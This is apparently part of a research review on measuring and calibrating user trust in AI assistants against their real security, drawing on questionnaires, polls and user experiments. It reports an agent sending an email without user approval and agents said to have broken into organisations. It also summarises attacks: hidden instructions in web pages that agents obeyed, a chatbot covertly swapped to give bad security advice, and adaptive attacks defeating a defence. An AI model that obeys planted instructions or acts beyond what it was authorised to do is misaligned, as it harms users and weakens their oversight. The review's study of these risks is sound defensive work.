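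The resulting questionnaire has 12 statements, which users rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, for example that the user is wary of the system or expects its actions to do harm. The other seven are positive statements about confidence, integrity, dependability, reliability, familiarity, security and trust. Researchers usually reverse the ratings for the distrust statements, then average all 12 ratings.

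The security statement, "The system provides security", doesn't cover whether an outsider could take over the system. In the ratings of words for trust in machines, "security" went together with "assurance" and "confidence", so people probably had a feeling of safety in mind. The owner of an email assistant might agree with the statement because the assistant catches phishing emails, even if a hidden instruction could make it forward the whole inbox.

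### Whether the answers mean anything

A questionnaire should be reliable, meaning its items give consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the scale, finds that the 2000 paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Jian, Bisantz and Drury may never have tried out the finished statements, since their participants rated only single words. The scale met six of the database's 13 criteria.

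Other researchers have since tested the questionnaire. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), an Australian team had 270 people read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that worked either well or badly, and then fill in the questionnaire. In a second study, another 270 people read about systems that did or didn't treat their users fairly.

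To check reliability, the researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items *k* and how strongly they correlate. If *r* is the average correlation between two items, and all items vary about equally, then

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 in both studies, which is high. With 12 items, that requires an average correlation between items of about 0.57. But a long questionnaire can have a good alpha even when its items correlate less strongly. With an average correlation of 0.3, 12 items would still give an alpha of 0.84.

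The evidence for validity was also good. Average trust was between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better systems. A statistical model that included the trust scores explained over 70% of the variation in people's stated willingness to use the system. People who generally trust machines also tended to have higher trust scores, though a general tendency to trust other people made little consistent difference.

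These tests varied how well and how fairly the systems worked, but not how well they resisted attack, so they don't show whether the score would fall if users learned that an otherwise excellent assistant was easy to hijack. The participants only read about the systems, and the researchers recorded their intentions, which may differ from what they would do.

Twelve questions are too many to ask after every task, so the same researchers made a version with three. Users rate whether they are confident in the assistant, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. Alpha was 0.97, which for three items means an average correlation of about 0.92, so the items are nearly redundant. The short version is convenient for tracking trust over a working day, but it omits the security statement and every statement about deception or harm.

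The original scale may also inflate trust ratings. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested it for bias and reported in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019) that it is skewed towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore hard to interpret by itself, but comparing two systems on the same scale still makes sense.

### Trust and distrust at the same time

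Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because words that people rated as close to trust got low ratings for distrust. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.95 for trust in machines. If trust and distrust are opposites, averaging the responses to all 12 statements is reasonable.

Later work suggests instead that trust and distrust are separate. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them. The answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than one. The Australian researchers also found two factors, but caution that these could have appeared only because some statements were worded negatively.

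Both results may be right, since they concern different things. "Trust" and "distrust" can be opposites in meaning even if one person feels some of each. Stanton and Jensen cite organisational research suggesting that the healthiest working relationships often combine high trust with high distrust, as in "trust but verify".

The difference matters for security. Suppose one user gives every positive statement a 6 because the assistant is useful, and every distrust statement a 6 because she knows it can be fooled. After the distrust ratings are reversed, her average is 4.3. A user who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout averages 4.0. The scores are close, but the first user is much more likely to check an unusual payment.

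Some experiments support this. In one that Stanton and Jensen describe, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most guessed "add two" and tested only sequences that fit their guess, so they never found out that any rising sequence fit the rule. People in a distrustful frame of mind more often tested sequences that broke the rule they had guessed. Researchers who want to know whether users would catch an attack should therefore report distrust separately from trust.

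### A scale made for AI

The Trust in AI Scale is a newer questionnaire that divides trust into more parts. It covers ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* describes how researchers collected 57 items from theory and older scales, tested them on 883 people and kept 30. They then checked those 30 items on another 1,204 people.

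The analysis assumes that each answer reflects both a person's overall trust and one specific dimension of trust. Someone who thinks an assistant is biased can therefore score low on unbiasedness but fairly high on overall trust. Older scales correlated mostly with overall trust and less with the specific dimensions, particularly vigilance, so the new scale probably measures something they miss.

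In a conference abstract, Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues report the reliability of a scale with this structure. The scale's groups of five items had alphas between 0.76 and 0.96. Overall trust accounted for 75 to 80% of the variation in the total score, and all the factors together accounted for 97 to 98%. The specific dimensions therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation, so two people with the same total can have different worries.

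Security isn't one of the six dimensions. A user's fear of hidden instructions might show up in their vigilance or integrity scores, but a low score on either could just as well come from another worry.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used the scale with 418 people in Britain who judged an AI system for recognising skin cancer. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the system made more mistakes in some sets than in others. Participants filled in the scale before and after seeing the cases. For each case, they also used sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

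The set each person saw accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in their final scores on the scale, compared with 6.4% of the variation in their case-by-case trust ratings. The scale was statistically reliable, but its scores hardly reflected how well the system had just performed. A long questionnaire about a system in general may mostly measure the attitude people already had.

The sliders had a different weakness: ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so participants barely distinguished the three, although theorists insist they are different. If people take "do you trust it?" to mean "is it usually right?", their answers contain little information about security. An assistant that writes excellent summaries would then be rated as highly trusted even if a stranger could easily hijack it.

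### What people actually do

Researchers can also skip the questions and observe behaviour. One common measure is how far people move towards advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a user guesses a repair will cost £400, the assistant estimates £600 and the user settles on £550, the weight is 150/200, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it completely.

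What users delegate to an agent reveals more about their trust than whether they take its advice. A researcher can record which accounts users connect, what spending limit they set and which tasks they still do themselves. A researcher can also record how users check the agent's work, such as whether they open the attachment before approving an email or how long an approval window stays on the screen. Chen's game used the same kind of measure for trust between AI agents.

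To measure whether users rely on an AI assistant appropriately, researchers have to know which of its suggestions were wrong and report two rates, the share of wrong suggestions that users accept and the share of right ones that they reject. The overall acceptance rate can hide the difference between careful and careless users. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right. One user accepts those 90 and rejects the other 10. Another approves 90 without reading them, of which 81 are right and 9 are wrong. Both accept 90%, but the second user has accepted 9 of the 10 wrong suggestions and rejected 9 of the 90 right ones. In security studies, researchers also have to plant attacks of their own, because real ones are too rare.

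### Why actions and stated trust differ

Stated trust is loosely connected with behaviour. Stanton and Jensen report that in early experiments, operators who said they trusted an automated system more also tended to use it more. But Gutzwiller and colleagues note that trust may not perfectly predict whether people rely on technology.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model partly explains why people's use of an AI system can differ from their trust in it. Two people may trust an assistant equally, but someone with £300 in the account might let it make payments while someone handling a company's payroll would not, because more money is at risk. A clerk with 200 invoices to process may also approve them all because checking takes time, even if she truthfully tells a researcher that she doesn't trust the software.

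People don't always choose whether to use an AI system or which settings it uses. An employer may require staff to use an assistant, or a provider may change the default settings. Claude Code users who stayed on auto mode when it became the default began to check less, whatever they thought of the product. A researcher who looked only at the number of approvals could mistake this drop in checking for an increase in trust.

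People's behaviour can also suggest less trust than they have. A bank employee may trust an assistant completely and still check every transfer because the bank's rules require it. Behaviour is better for estimating how much damage an attack could do, since a hijacked assistant can use any access people have given it, regardless of how much they say they trust it. Questionnaires are better for finding out what people would do if the rules or the defaults changed.

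### Measuring the calibration gap

Neither method shows whether trust is justified. To find out, researchers have to compare users' trust with the system's trustworthiness. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) notes that researchers define and measure "trust calibration" differently, and focuses on an earlier step, whether people assess trustworthiness accurately.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that makes the comparison while someone is using it. They published it in September 2026. After each exchange, the software calculates

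gap = human trust − estimated trustworthiness

Both numbers run from 0 to 1. The software treats the user as over-trusting if the gap is above a threshold, under-trusting if it is below minus the threshold, and well calibrated if it is in between. The threshold was lowest for the tasks that Ding and colleagues considered riskiest. It was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

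The human trust score starts from a questionnaire. After that, whether the user accepts or rejects each answer has a weight of about 85%, and the user's ratings of the answer, such as how reliable and predictable it was, make up the other 15%. Combining behaviour and opinion is reasonable given the weaknesses of each, though Ding and colleagues chose the weights by judgement.

The software's trust estimate comes from a method that divides belief into three parts, one for evidence that the system is trustworthy, one for evidence that it isn't, and one for uncertainty. The estimate is the first part plus half of the third. The parts started at 0.85, 0 and 0.15, giving an initial estimate of 0.925. Hidden observers sometimes altered a request so that the chatbot would give a flawed answer. They then recorded how serious the flaw was, and the software lowered its estimate.

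Fifteen people took part, in 144 recorded steps. One of them, who had no legal training, worked on a legal task. The early part of the session went like this:

| Step | What happened | Human trust | Estimated trustworthiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Observer planted a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | Participant's trust rose | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
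| 5 | Observer planted another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant reacted | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |

The gap at step 5 is partly an effect of timing. The software lowered the machine number before the participant had seen the flawed answer, and it could record the participant's reaction only at the next step. Across all the sessions, though, human trust didn't change after 16 of 25 planted flaws. The numbers don't show whether people often missed the flaws or noticed them and didn't mind.

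The software also classed all 15 participants as under-trusting before they had typed anything. Their starting trust averaged 0.658, while the chatbot's starting value was 0.925, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. A high MMLU score doesn't establish that a chatbot is good at a particular legal task, so the "under-trust" came from the choice of starting value.

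The thresholds also had problems. They marked 103 of the 144 steps (71.5%) as miscalibrated. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the lowest share of marked steps (64%), because the gaps there happened to be smaller. A gap of 0.07 doesn't mean the same thing in every setting, because the two numbers being compared come from different kinds of evidence and nobody has shown that their scales match.

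Ding and colleagues included items on privacy concern and risk aversion in their starting questionnaire but forgot to reverse-score them, so people who worried more about privacy began with higher trust scores. Participants could also see the scores on the screen, which may have influenced their ratings.

Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of their software and don't draw conclusions about users in general. They now think a system should compare the evidence behind the user's trust score and the estimated trustworthiness score, instead of subtracting one from the other. A user might trust a chatbot at 0.7 because it is polite, while its trustworthiness is estimated at 0.7 because it is accurate but leaks data. The difference between the scores would be zero even though the user has misunderstood the system.

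### Putting a number on security

To measure whether people trust a system more than its security justifies, researchers need a value for how secure it is. An accuracy test can give a fairly stable number because its questions don't change in response to the system, but a security value depends on whether the attackers adapt to the defence. For example, the tests by Nasr and colleagues would give the defence MELON a security value of 1 against standard attacks and 0.11 against adaptive ones.

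The unit of counting makes a large difference as well. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, the share of failed attempts gives a security value of 0.994, while the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed gives 0.675. Take a user with a trust score of 0.85 and apply CRiDiT's threshold for hiring:

counting attempts: 0.85 − 0.994 = −0.144, so the user is under-trusting

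counting scenarios: 0.85 − 0.675 = +0.175, so the user is over-trusting

The same person would trust the system too little by one count and too much by the other, although both counts come from the same test. The scenario count is more relevant to someone who faces a persistent attacker, and the attempt count to someone who might receive a single hostile email.

Neither count includes the size of the loss, which depends on the assistant's permissions. NIST's formula does include risk, but the user has to guess its value.

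Researchers would learn more by asking narrower questions in both trust surveys and security tests. "Would you let the assistant pay a new supplier without checking?" specifies a task and a possible loss, and a security team can test how often an attacker with a given number of tries could exploit that permission. A statement as general as "I can trust the system" has no particular test result to compare it with.

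## Whether security failures lower users' trust

Growing security risks will lower people's trust in AI systems only if users see or hear about a failure and then hold it against the system they use. The evidence comes mostly from opinion polls and small experiments.

### Low trust alongside heavy use

Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI, but 66% used it regularly, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

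American polls show a similar combination. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably, and that their trust in it remained low. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that June, 40% of Americans said they used AI regularly and 73% said they were worried about its increasing use, up from 68% in 2023 (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*).

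All of these surveys came before July 2026, when agents in security tests broke into real organisations. Those incidents therefore did not cause the low trust that the surveys found, though they may have lowered it further.

### Telling security apart from other worries

People have many reasons to dislike AI, and a general question about trust combines them. Some pollsters ask about the reasons separately. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from April in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. For job creation, 56% said it hurts and 21% said it helps. Privacy is the closer of these two topics to security, but voters who worry about privacy may be thinking of the data AI companies collect rather than the risk that someone will steal it.

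Worry about jobs also seems to affect people's answers to other questions about AI. In a May CBS News poll of 2,064 adults, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 78% said AI companies seek more power for themselves (CBS News, 2026). In a mid-September CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Someone who fears for their job may also give gloomy answers about hacking, so even if the same people distrust AI and fear attacks, that doesn't show that one caused the other.

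A few poll questions concern attacks. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the country within 20 years. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems. However, a person can believe that AI is good at breaking into systems and still trust an AI assistant, perhaps even more because it seems so capable.

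In the September CBS poll, more people worried about others using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own, although most worried about both. Neither question covered the risk of someone hijacking the respondent's own assistant. These polls provide the least information about that risk, although it is the most relevant one to someone deciding whether to connect an inbox to an assistant.

### Before and after July 2026

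The best opportunity to see whether security failures affect public opinion came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic found similar incidents of its own. Several pollsters asked the same question before and shortly after these events.

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 people from 29 July to 10 August (AP-NORC, *State of Facts 2026 Topline*, 2026). Interviews began nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. In the survey, 52% said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, up from 44% in 2025, while the share who said it would do more to help fell from 22% to 14% (AP-NORC, *State of the facts 2026*, 2026).

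If the 2025 sample was about as large, chance could explain a change of roughly four points, or slightly more after weighting, so the eight-point shift is probably real. But the comparison covers a whole year, and Quinnipiac had already found opinion worsening in March. The AP-NORC figures would look much the same if opinion had worsened steadily and the July incidents had no effect.

Opinion hardly moved at all on another question. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares late 2024 with August 2026. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed and stood at 46%, but the two parties swapped places:

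| | Late 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats confident in AI | 56% | 44% |
| Republicans confident in AI | 45% | 56% |

Politics explains these changes better than the security incidents do, because news of a break-in is unlikely to raise Republicans' confidence by 11 points while lowering Democrats' by 12. The incidents may still have had some effect, since Republican confidence could have risen further without them, but a partisan shift this large would easily hide it.

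Ipsos (2026) asked people on 28 and 29 July whom they would trust to create news reports: humans, AI, humans using AI, or none of these. The share choosing humans was 55%, down from 59% a year earlier. If the break-ins had driven people away from AI, that share would probably have risen. However, a four-point change could be due to chance in a typical poll of about 1,000 people, and views on who should write the news have more to do with misinformation than with hacking.

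The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 people in February and March 2026 and a similar number between 16 June and 19 July, finishing the day before OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face. Those answers could serve as a baseline for better comparisons later.

To isolate the effect of the incidents, researchers would have to question the same people again and compare those who had heard of the break-ins with those who hadn't:

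estimated effect = change among those who heard − change among those who didn't

If trust fell by six points in the first group and four in the second, the incidents would account for about two points. That estimate would still be uncertain, because people who follow technology news differ from people who don't, and other stories in the same weeks may have affected the two groups differently.

### Attacks that users may not notice

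Experiments can come closer to showing cause, because the researchers decide who experiences an attack. For *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) created 234 hostile web pages by adding six kinds of attack to 39 everyday tasks, such as looking up a flight booking. Some pages asked for irrelevant private details, such as a credit score. Others had a preselected paid subscription, or a privacy policy with malicious instructions in the small print.

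Six AI agents tried all the pages. They followed the small print in 18% to 74% of cases, and all but one of them left the paid subscription turned on at least 87% of the time. The most cautious agent, OpenAI's Operator, avoided most of the other attacks. But it usually stopped or asked for confirmation when it encountered sensitive information, so it completed only about half its tasks at best. These agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

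The researchers also had 39 people do six tasks each, one with each kind of attack, using the details of a fictional person. Before and after each task, participants rated how willing they would be to delegate it to an AI agent, on a seven-point scale. They did badly against the attacks. All but one accepted the malicious privacy policy, and 35 of the 39 went on to enter sensitive information that the task didn't require. (How well they dealt with the paid subscription is unclear, because the paper gives both 77% and 36% as the share who left it on.)

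Participants' willingness to delegate didn't change significantly after any of the six attacks. Chen and colleagues conclude that participants had limited awareness of the risks and kept trusting agents despite them. The limited awareness is plausible, since people who accept a malicious policy without noticing it have learned nothing that would lower their trust.

But the participants did the tasks themselves and never watched an agent do them, so the experiment doesn't show that people keep trusting an agent after it fails. It's also unclear what a participant who noticed the trick should have concluded. They might think an agent would fall for it too, or hope that it would read the small print more carefully than they had.

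The sample of 39 people was also too small to rule out a modest drop in willingness. With that many people, a comparison like this has a good chance of detecting a change only if it is around half a standard deviation or larger.

### A chatbot that gave bad advice

In another experiment, people used a compromised system. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, told 15 people who didn't work in security that they were testing a new chatbot for security advice. Each had to set up a laptop for working from home, with five tasks covering passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks.

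For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a model that the researchers had trained to give sound advice. They then secretly switched to one that they had trained to give bad advice, with reasons to match. It recommended passwords of three or four characters, for example, because these are easy to remember. The order of the topics varied, so each topic came up with both versions. After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were:

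| Topic | Sound version: trusted / distrusted | Bad version: trusted / distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 9 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
| Firewall | 6 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Antivirus | 8 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| Encryption | 8 / 1 | 1 / 4 |
| Screen lock | 3 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| Total | 34 / 8 | 11 / 17 |

Participants trusted the sound version of the chatbot in 81% of the ratings and the tampered version in 39%, though nobody realised that someone had tampered with it. One participant, whom the chatbot told to disable the screen lock, thought it was trying to save time and had forgotten about security. A security failure can therefore lower trust even when users don't recognise it as one.

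How people explain a security failure affects what they do next. People who think a chatbot is unreliable only on screen locks may still believe what it says about antivirus software, but they would presumably stop using it altogether if they knew an attacker controlled it.

Participants mostly judged the advice by whether it sounded right. The bad version recommended running several antivirus programs at once, which can cause problems, but four of six participants trusted it because extra protection seemed sensible. Five of eight distrusted the good version's advice on screen locks, which included some dubious made-up suggestions, such as leaving the screen unlocked for half an hour. One person also found the good version unhelpful when it correctly advised that the default firewall settings would be fine for most people.

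Participants often followed advice they distrusted. Eight followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. One wrote that they had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them anyway because they had no experience of their own. Another doubted the password advice but still made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet.

With only 15 participants, the exact percentages mean little. The bad advice always came in the last two tasks, when participants may have been tired or impatient. Lit and colleagues classified middling trust ratings partly by whether the participant had followed the advice, so their measure of trust isn't independent of behaviour. Participants also couldn't search the web, so some may have followed advice they would have checked at home.

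### Mistakes that users can see

Hallucinations, false statements that a language model makes up and presents as fact, are a much more familiar failure than attacks. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey about ChatGPT of 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. The 187 who had used such a system answered questions about how hallucinations had affected their trust. It was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%.

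Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations don't cause a general loss of trust, and that users adjust their trust to the situation. Half of the users reported trusting the system less, so this reading is somewhat generous, but it fits many of the comments. One person trusted ChatGPT fully when a mistake wouldn't matter and less when the answer had to be right. Another wrote, "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less."

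The 49% is hard to interpret. About a third of users had never noticed a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had, so their trust may have stayed the same because they had nothing to react to. Others had been sceptical from the start and had little trust to lose.

At least two participants lost trust while taking the survey, when they saw its example of a hallucination. This makes the survey less reliable as a record of past experience, but it suggests that people can lose trust just by learning about a kind of failure. Publicity about attacks might have the same effect on users who have never experienced one. Nobody followed up with these participants, so their loss of trust may have been brief.

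The comparison between hallucinations and attacks is also limited because a hallucination may contradict something the user knows, whereas an attacker can design a false statement to be believable. Although 38% of users said they always check ChatGPT's output, some of them also admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically. A hostile email that makes an assistant leave out the landlord's warning would exploit this habit.

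### Acting without asking

People can also lose trust in an agent that does its job reasonably well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can write files, run commands and send email. All the documents were fake and the email account was set up for the test. The students rated their trust after each of five tasks, and how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, both on a scale from 1 to 5:

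| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least with the email, which it sent without showing them first. All 20 mentioned this as a risk. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

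Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", where users object to an action they hadn't authorised even though the result is good. The comments support this, but the ratings are less clear because the email also had the lowest score for success. Some of the lost trust may have come from emails that weren't very good. The email task was also the only one that reached another person and couldn't be undone.

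An AI assistant can act without permission even when no attacker is involved. A hijacked assistant does the same when it pays a forged invoice or writes to a stranger, and a user who sees this happen would probably react at least as strongly. The user would have nothing to react to if a theft left no trace in the sent folder.

Eighteen of the 20 students considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none refused to use it in future. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. The students had technical backgrounds and used a test account, so people with real money and correspondence at stake may be more cautious.

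### Trust, privacy and willingness to delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) used a larger survey to examine which attitudes go with handing tasks to an agent. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI each rated nine tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel, health or personal finance. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do, from none (0) to all (4).

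Each extra point of trust in the agent (on a five-point scale) was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation, after accounting for differences between tasks and people. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for that task or expected it to save them money. Concern about privacy made almost no difference (0.003 points).

This result shows only that privacy concern adds little to predicting delegation once trust is known. The researchers compared people with the same level of trust. If worry about data lowers people's trust in an agent, and lower trust makes them delegate less, this comparison removes the effect it is meant to find. People may therefore still care about their data when they delegate.

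The privacy questions covered data shared with third parties and sensitive information that the AI might infer. They didn't deal directly with attacks, so a respondent could be unworried about data sharing and inference but still fear a hijacking. The sample also favoured AI, with 62% holding a positive view of it, and the tasks were hypothetical.

Participants also described in their own words how they would want the AI to do a task. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or overrule its actions. In the OpenClaw experiment, by contrast, after students saw the agent send an email without a preview, 18 of 20 wrote that they wanted one. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but people may not think about oversight until an agent does something they didn't expect.

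### Why use grows while trust stays low

People can use a system they don't trust very much, because most of what they use it for isn't very risky. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, people take a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Suppose someone's trust in an assistant is 5 out of 10, and the perceived risk is 1 for finding recipes, 3 for drafting emails and 7 for paying bills. They will use it for recipes and emails but not for bills. If a news story about hacking lowers their trust to 4, their use won't change. If the provider then adds a travel planner with a perceived risk of 2, they will use the assistant more than before, although they trust it less.

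Many polls also measure views of AI's effect on society, but people have personal reasons for using AI or avoiding it. Someone can consistently believe that AI is bad for the country and useful in their own life. In a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% said the same about the risk to the average American. In the Fox News poll, negative views outnumbered positive ones by 50 points on privacy but by only 5 on people's daily lives.

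Using AI may also make people want to use it more. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, though this may be because people who like automation are the first to try it. Some people also don't know enough to do the job without help, as with the firewall instructions.

How much people use AI is a poor measure of whether security failures have damaged their trust. Use may change very little when trust falls, since Rutgers University found that 48% of people who use AI daily are worried about it. Falling trust might show up first in smaller decisions that the polls don't record, such as lowering an AI's spending limit or reading a message before the AI sends it.

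## Bringing trust into line with actual security

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how trustworthy a system is. Making people trust an assistant more is therefore an improvement only if they trusted it too little before. Suppose an assistant would save an office £3,000 a year in staff time. If attacks through it would cost £500 a year on average, an office that refuses it out of distrust gives up £2,500 a year. If attacks would cost £8,000, an office that adopts it loses £5,000 a year. Advertising that made both offices more trusting would help the first and harm the second.

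If staff trust an assistant more than its security justifies, the provider can fix the assistant or remove some of its permissions instead of trying to lower their trust. Most research on trust deals with changing users' opinions, and many experiments measure only whether trust went up or down, without comparing it with how good the system was.

### Telling users about limits

The skin-cancer experiment by Ventura and colleagues did make that comparison. Before judging any cases, participants got one of five introductions to the AI system. One group saw no examples of its predictions. A second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, but was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction, even though the patient's skin was the same. That is close to a security warning,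 because attackers exploit the same weakness when they alter an input to fool a model.

The warned group did take in the warning, scoring 3.99 out of 5 on questions that checked this, compared with 3.40 for the others. But the warning had little effect on calibration. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust in individual predictions with six measures of the system's performance. The warned group differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of the six, but didn't differ significantly on any of them from the people who had seen examples. On the longer trust questionnaire, the differences disappeared once the analysis controlled for how readily people trust AI in general.

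The cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the system's performance, and the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than information given in advance. That may be true, but these figures overstate the difference. The system did better on some sets of cases than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if every participant had given the same rating.

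Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either, which is not very surprising because participants never found out which predictions were wrong. Users of an email assistant are similarly unlikely to find out when a well-made attack has succeeded.

Warnings can also lower people's stated trust in a system without clearly reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule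 out an effect of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation on these outcomes, so the banner may have helped a little. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

A warning about hidden instructions in emails might work better than one about flattery, because flattery works on people's view of themselves. But it would still need to tell users what to do. "This assistant can be fooled" applies to every email, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. A warning could instead specify when to check and how: "This assistant can't tell whether new bank details are genuine, so phone the supplier." Neither experiment tested a warning of that kind.

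### Giving users control

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on for AI agents that browse the web. A small language model on the user's computer looks for personal information on each page and hides it before the agent sees the page. For the most sensitive kinds, such as financial details and ID numbers, the add-on pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access. For less sensitive kinds, such as names and addresses, it shows a notice without pausing the agent.

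Fourteen people each tried three versions: the full add-on, one that showed notices but offered no choice, and one with neither notices nor choice. Trust differed significantly between the versions. The full add-on scored better than the version with neither feature on all three questions about privacy protection and concern, and 13 of the 14 people preferred it for their own use.

Participants found notices without control the most unpleasant. Of six workload ratings, only frustration differed significantly, and it was higher with notices alone than with the full add-on. One participant disliked being told that the agent was about to use private data without being able to stop it: "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." A provider that lists everything its assistant reads but doesn't let users restrict that access may therefore worry them without protecting them.

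Having control also meant making frequent decisions, which several participants found burdensome, though this appeared in the interviews and not in the ratings. One said that if he had to supervise the agent constantly, he might as well do the job himself. Other participants allowed whatever the task seemed to need. Notices that contained web code or addresses were useless to people who couldn't read them, but a plain label such as a document's name let them decide quickly.

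The additional trust may not have been justified. In a separate test on 2,189 pieces of personal information, the add-on's model averaged 75.4% accuracy. It was very accurate on financial details, but only 72.5% accurate on ID numbers and 71.1% on online identities. Users can click on information the model missed to hide it, but participants rarely did, partly because they assumed the agent needed it. If an add-on makes people feel safer but misses much of their private data, they may trust the agent too much.

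PrivWeb improves security regardless of how users feel. An agent can't leak information it never received, so hiding data limits what an attacker could steal by hijacking the agent. But Zhang and colleagues designed the add-on for agents that are careless with data and didn't test it against attacks. An attacker would presumably try to make the agent give users a convincing reason to share the data, and users who allow whatever the task seems to need would often agree.

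### Repairing trust after a failure

After a security failure, users should lose trust in proportion to what the failure reveals about the system, then regain as much as the repair justifies. Researchers who study trust repair have mostly asked how to restore trust at all.

One possibility is to let people see a safeguard catch the error. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 157 people who played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In half the versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. Depending on the version, the adviser found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or had an AI assistant that monitored the conversation and raised the problem unprompted. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

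The mistake did no harm, but it reduced participants' trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again. They did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. Whether the adviser had called on the AI or the AI had stepped in automatically made no significant difference, though the sample could have been too small to show a slight one. The AI was also right every time, which gave participants little reason to revise their opinion of it.

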